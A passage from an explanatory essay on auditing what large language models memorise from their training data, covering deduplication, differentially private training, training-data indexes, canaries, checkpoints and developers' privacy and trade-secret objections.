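Using a smaller model protects rare texts much better than repeated ones. Even Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, reproduced every text that had 50 copies in its training data. Shrinking a model also makes it worse at ordinary tasks, so few developers would do it for privacy alone. A small model makes more sense for a narrow product trained on sensitive records, where it may perform well enough.

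The most promising combination is careful deduplication followed by differentially private training on the remaining sensitive data. Deduplication reduces most texts to a few exposures, and private training limits what the model can retain from those. The fine-tuning results suggest this is feasible for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters if the developer can accept lower accuracy. They don't show that it would work for pretraining a much larger model.

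### Records that would separate the causes

The documents on the EDPB's list include source URLs, the measures taken for each source and the results of attack tests. An auditor could not work out from these how often a model processed a disputed text. The developer also has to record how many passes it made over each source and how it deduplicated the data, including the similarity threshold and whether it compared documents across sources.

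A searchable index of the final training data would supply the copy count. It would be more useful than a fixed list of counts because nobody knows in advance which texts will lead to a complaint. The index should include data from fine-tuning and later stages. Searches should ignore differences in quotation marks and line breaks, which caused Nik Khah's searches to return zero matches for texts that were present. A separate search for near-duplicates would find edited versions.

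Canaries, which are texts planted in the training data at random copy counts, would show how memorization varies with copy count in the audited model. The auditor could then compare the disputed text with canaries that had a similar number of copies, instead of using a dose-response curve from another model.

The extra copies have to go in after deduplication, which would otherwise remove them. A second set added beforehand, with some copies lightly edited, would show how much repetition deduplication misses.

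Intermediate checkpoints help auditors assess the effects of structure and timing if the developer also records the order of the data. They show whether the model could complete the passage before its first exposure and whether recall faded afterwards. To isolate the effect of capacity, the auditor would also need a smaller model trained on the same data. Many developers already train small models to plan a large run, so keeping one or two may take little extra effort.

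### Developers' objections

An audit does not require a developer to publish details of its training data. An auditor bound by confidentiality could submit a passage and receive only a count, which would address most of the developer's concerns about disclosure. A developer can reasonably argue that its data mixture is a trade secret, since copy counts and the number of training passes would show competitors which sources it values. A public index would also help attackers choose which texts to try to extract. Regulators can already press for documentation, because under the EDPB's opinion an authority that cannot confirm effective measures may conclude that the developer has failed its duty of accountability.

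Some records take more resources to produce and keep than others. Settings and pass counts take almost none. Canaries can take up a tiny share of the data, as they did in *Hubble*. A checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 100 of them fit in 1.6 terabytes. For a trillion-parameter model, 100 checkpoints would take 200 terabytes, and a rule might reasonably require only ten checkpoints. An index of trillions of tokens takes more resources, but researchers have already built such indexes for public corpora. Only retraining a large model without a disputed text is usually too much to require.

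Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. An index keeps personal data searchable long after training ends, which conflicts with the principle that developers should hold no more of it than they need. A developer could store hashes of short passages instead of the text, so that an auditor who already has a passage could check for it but couldn't browse the corpus.

Hashing misses passages with small edits unless the developer hashes many overlapping fragments. Anyone who obtains the hashes can also guess short secrets such as phone numbers, because a computer can try all 10 billion ten-digit numbers. Hashing with a secret key held by an independent body would stop outsiders from doing this. For the most sensitive sources, it may be better to delete the text on schedule and keep only aggregate counts and the canary results, even though an auditor could then say less about any individual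 complaint.
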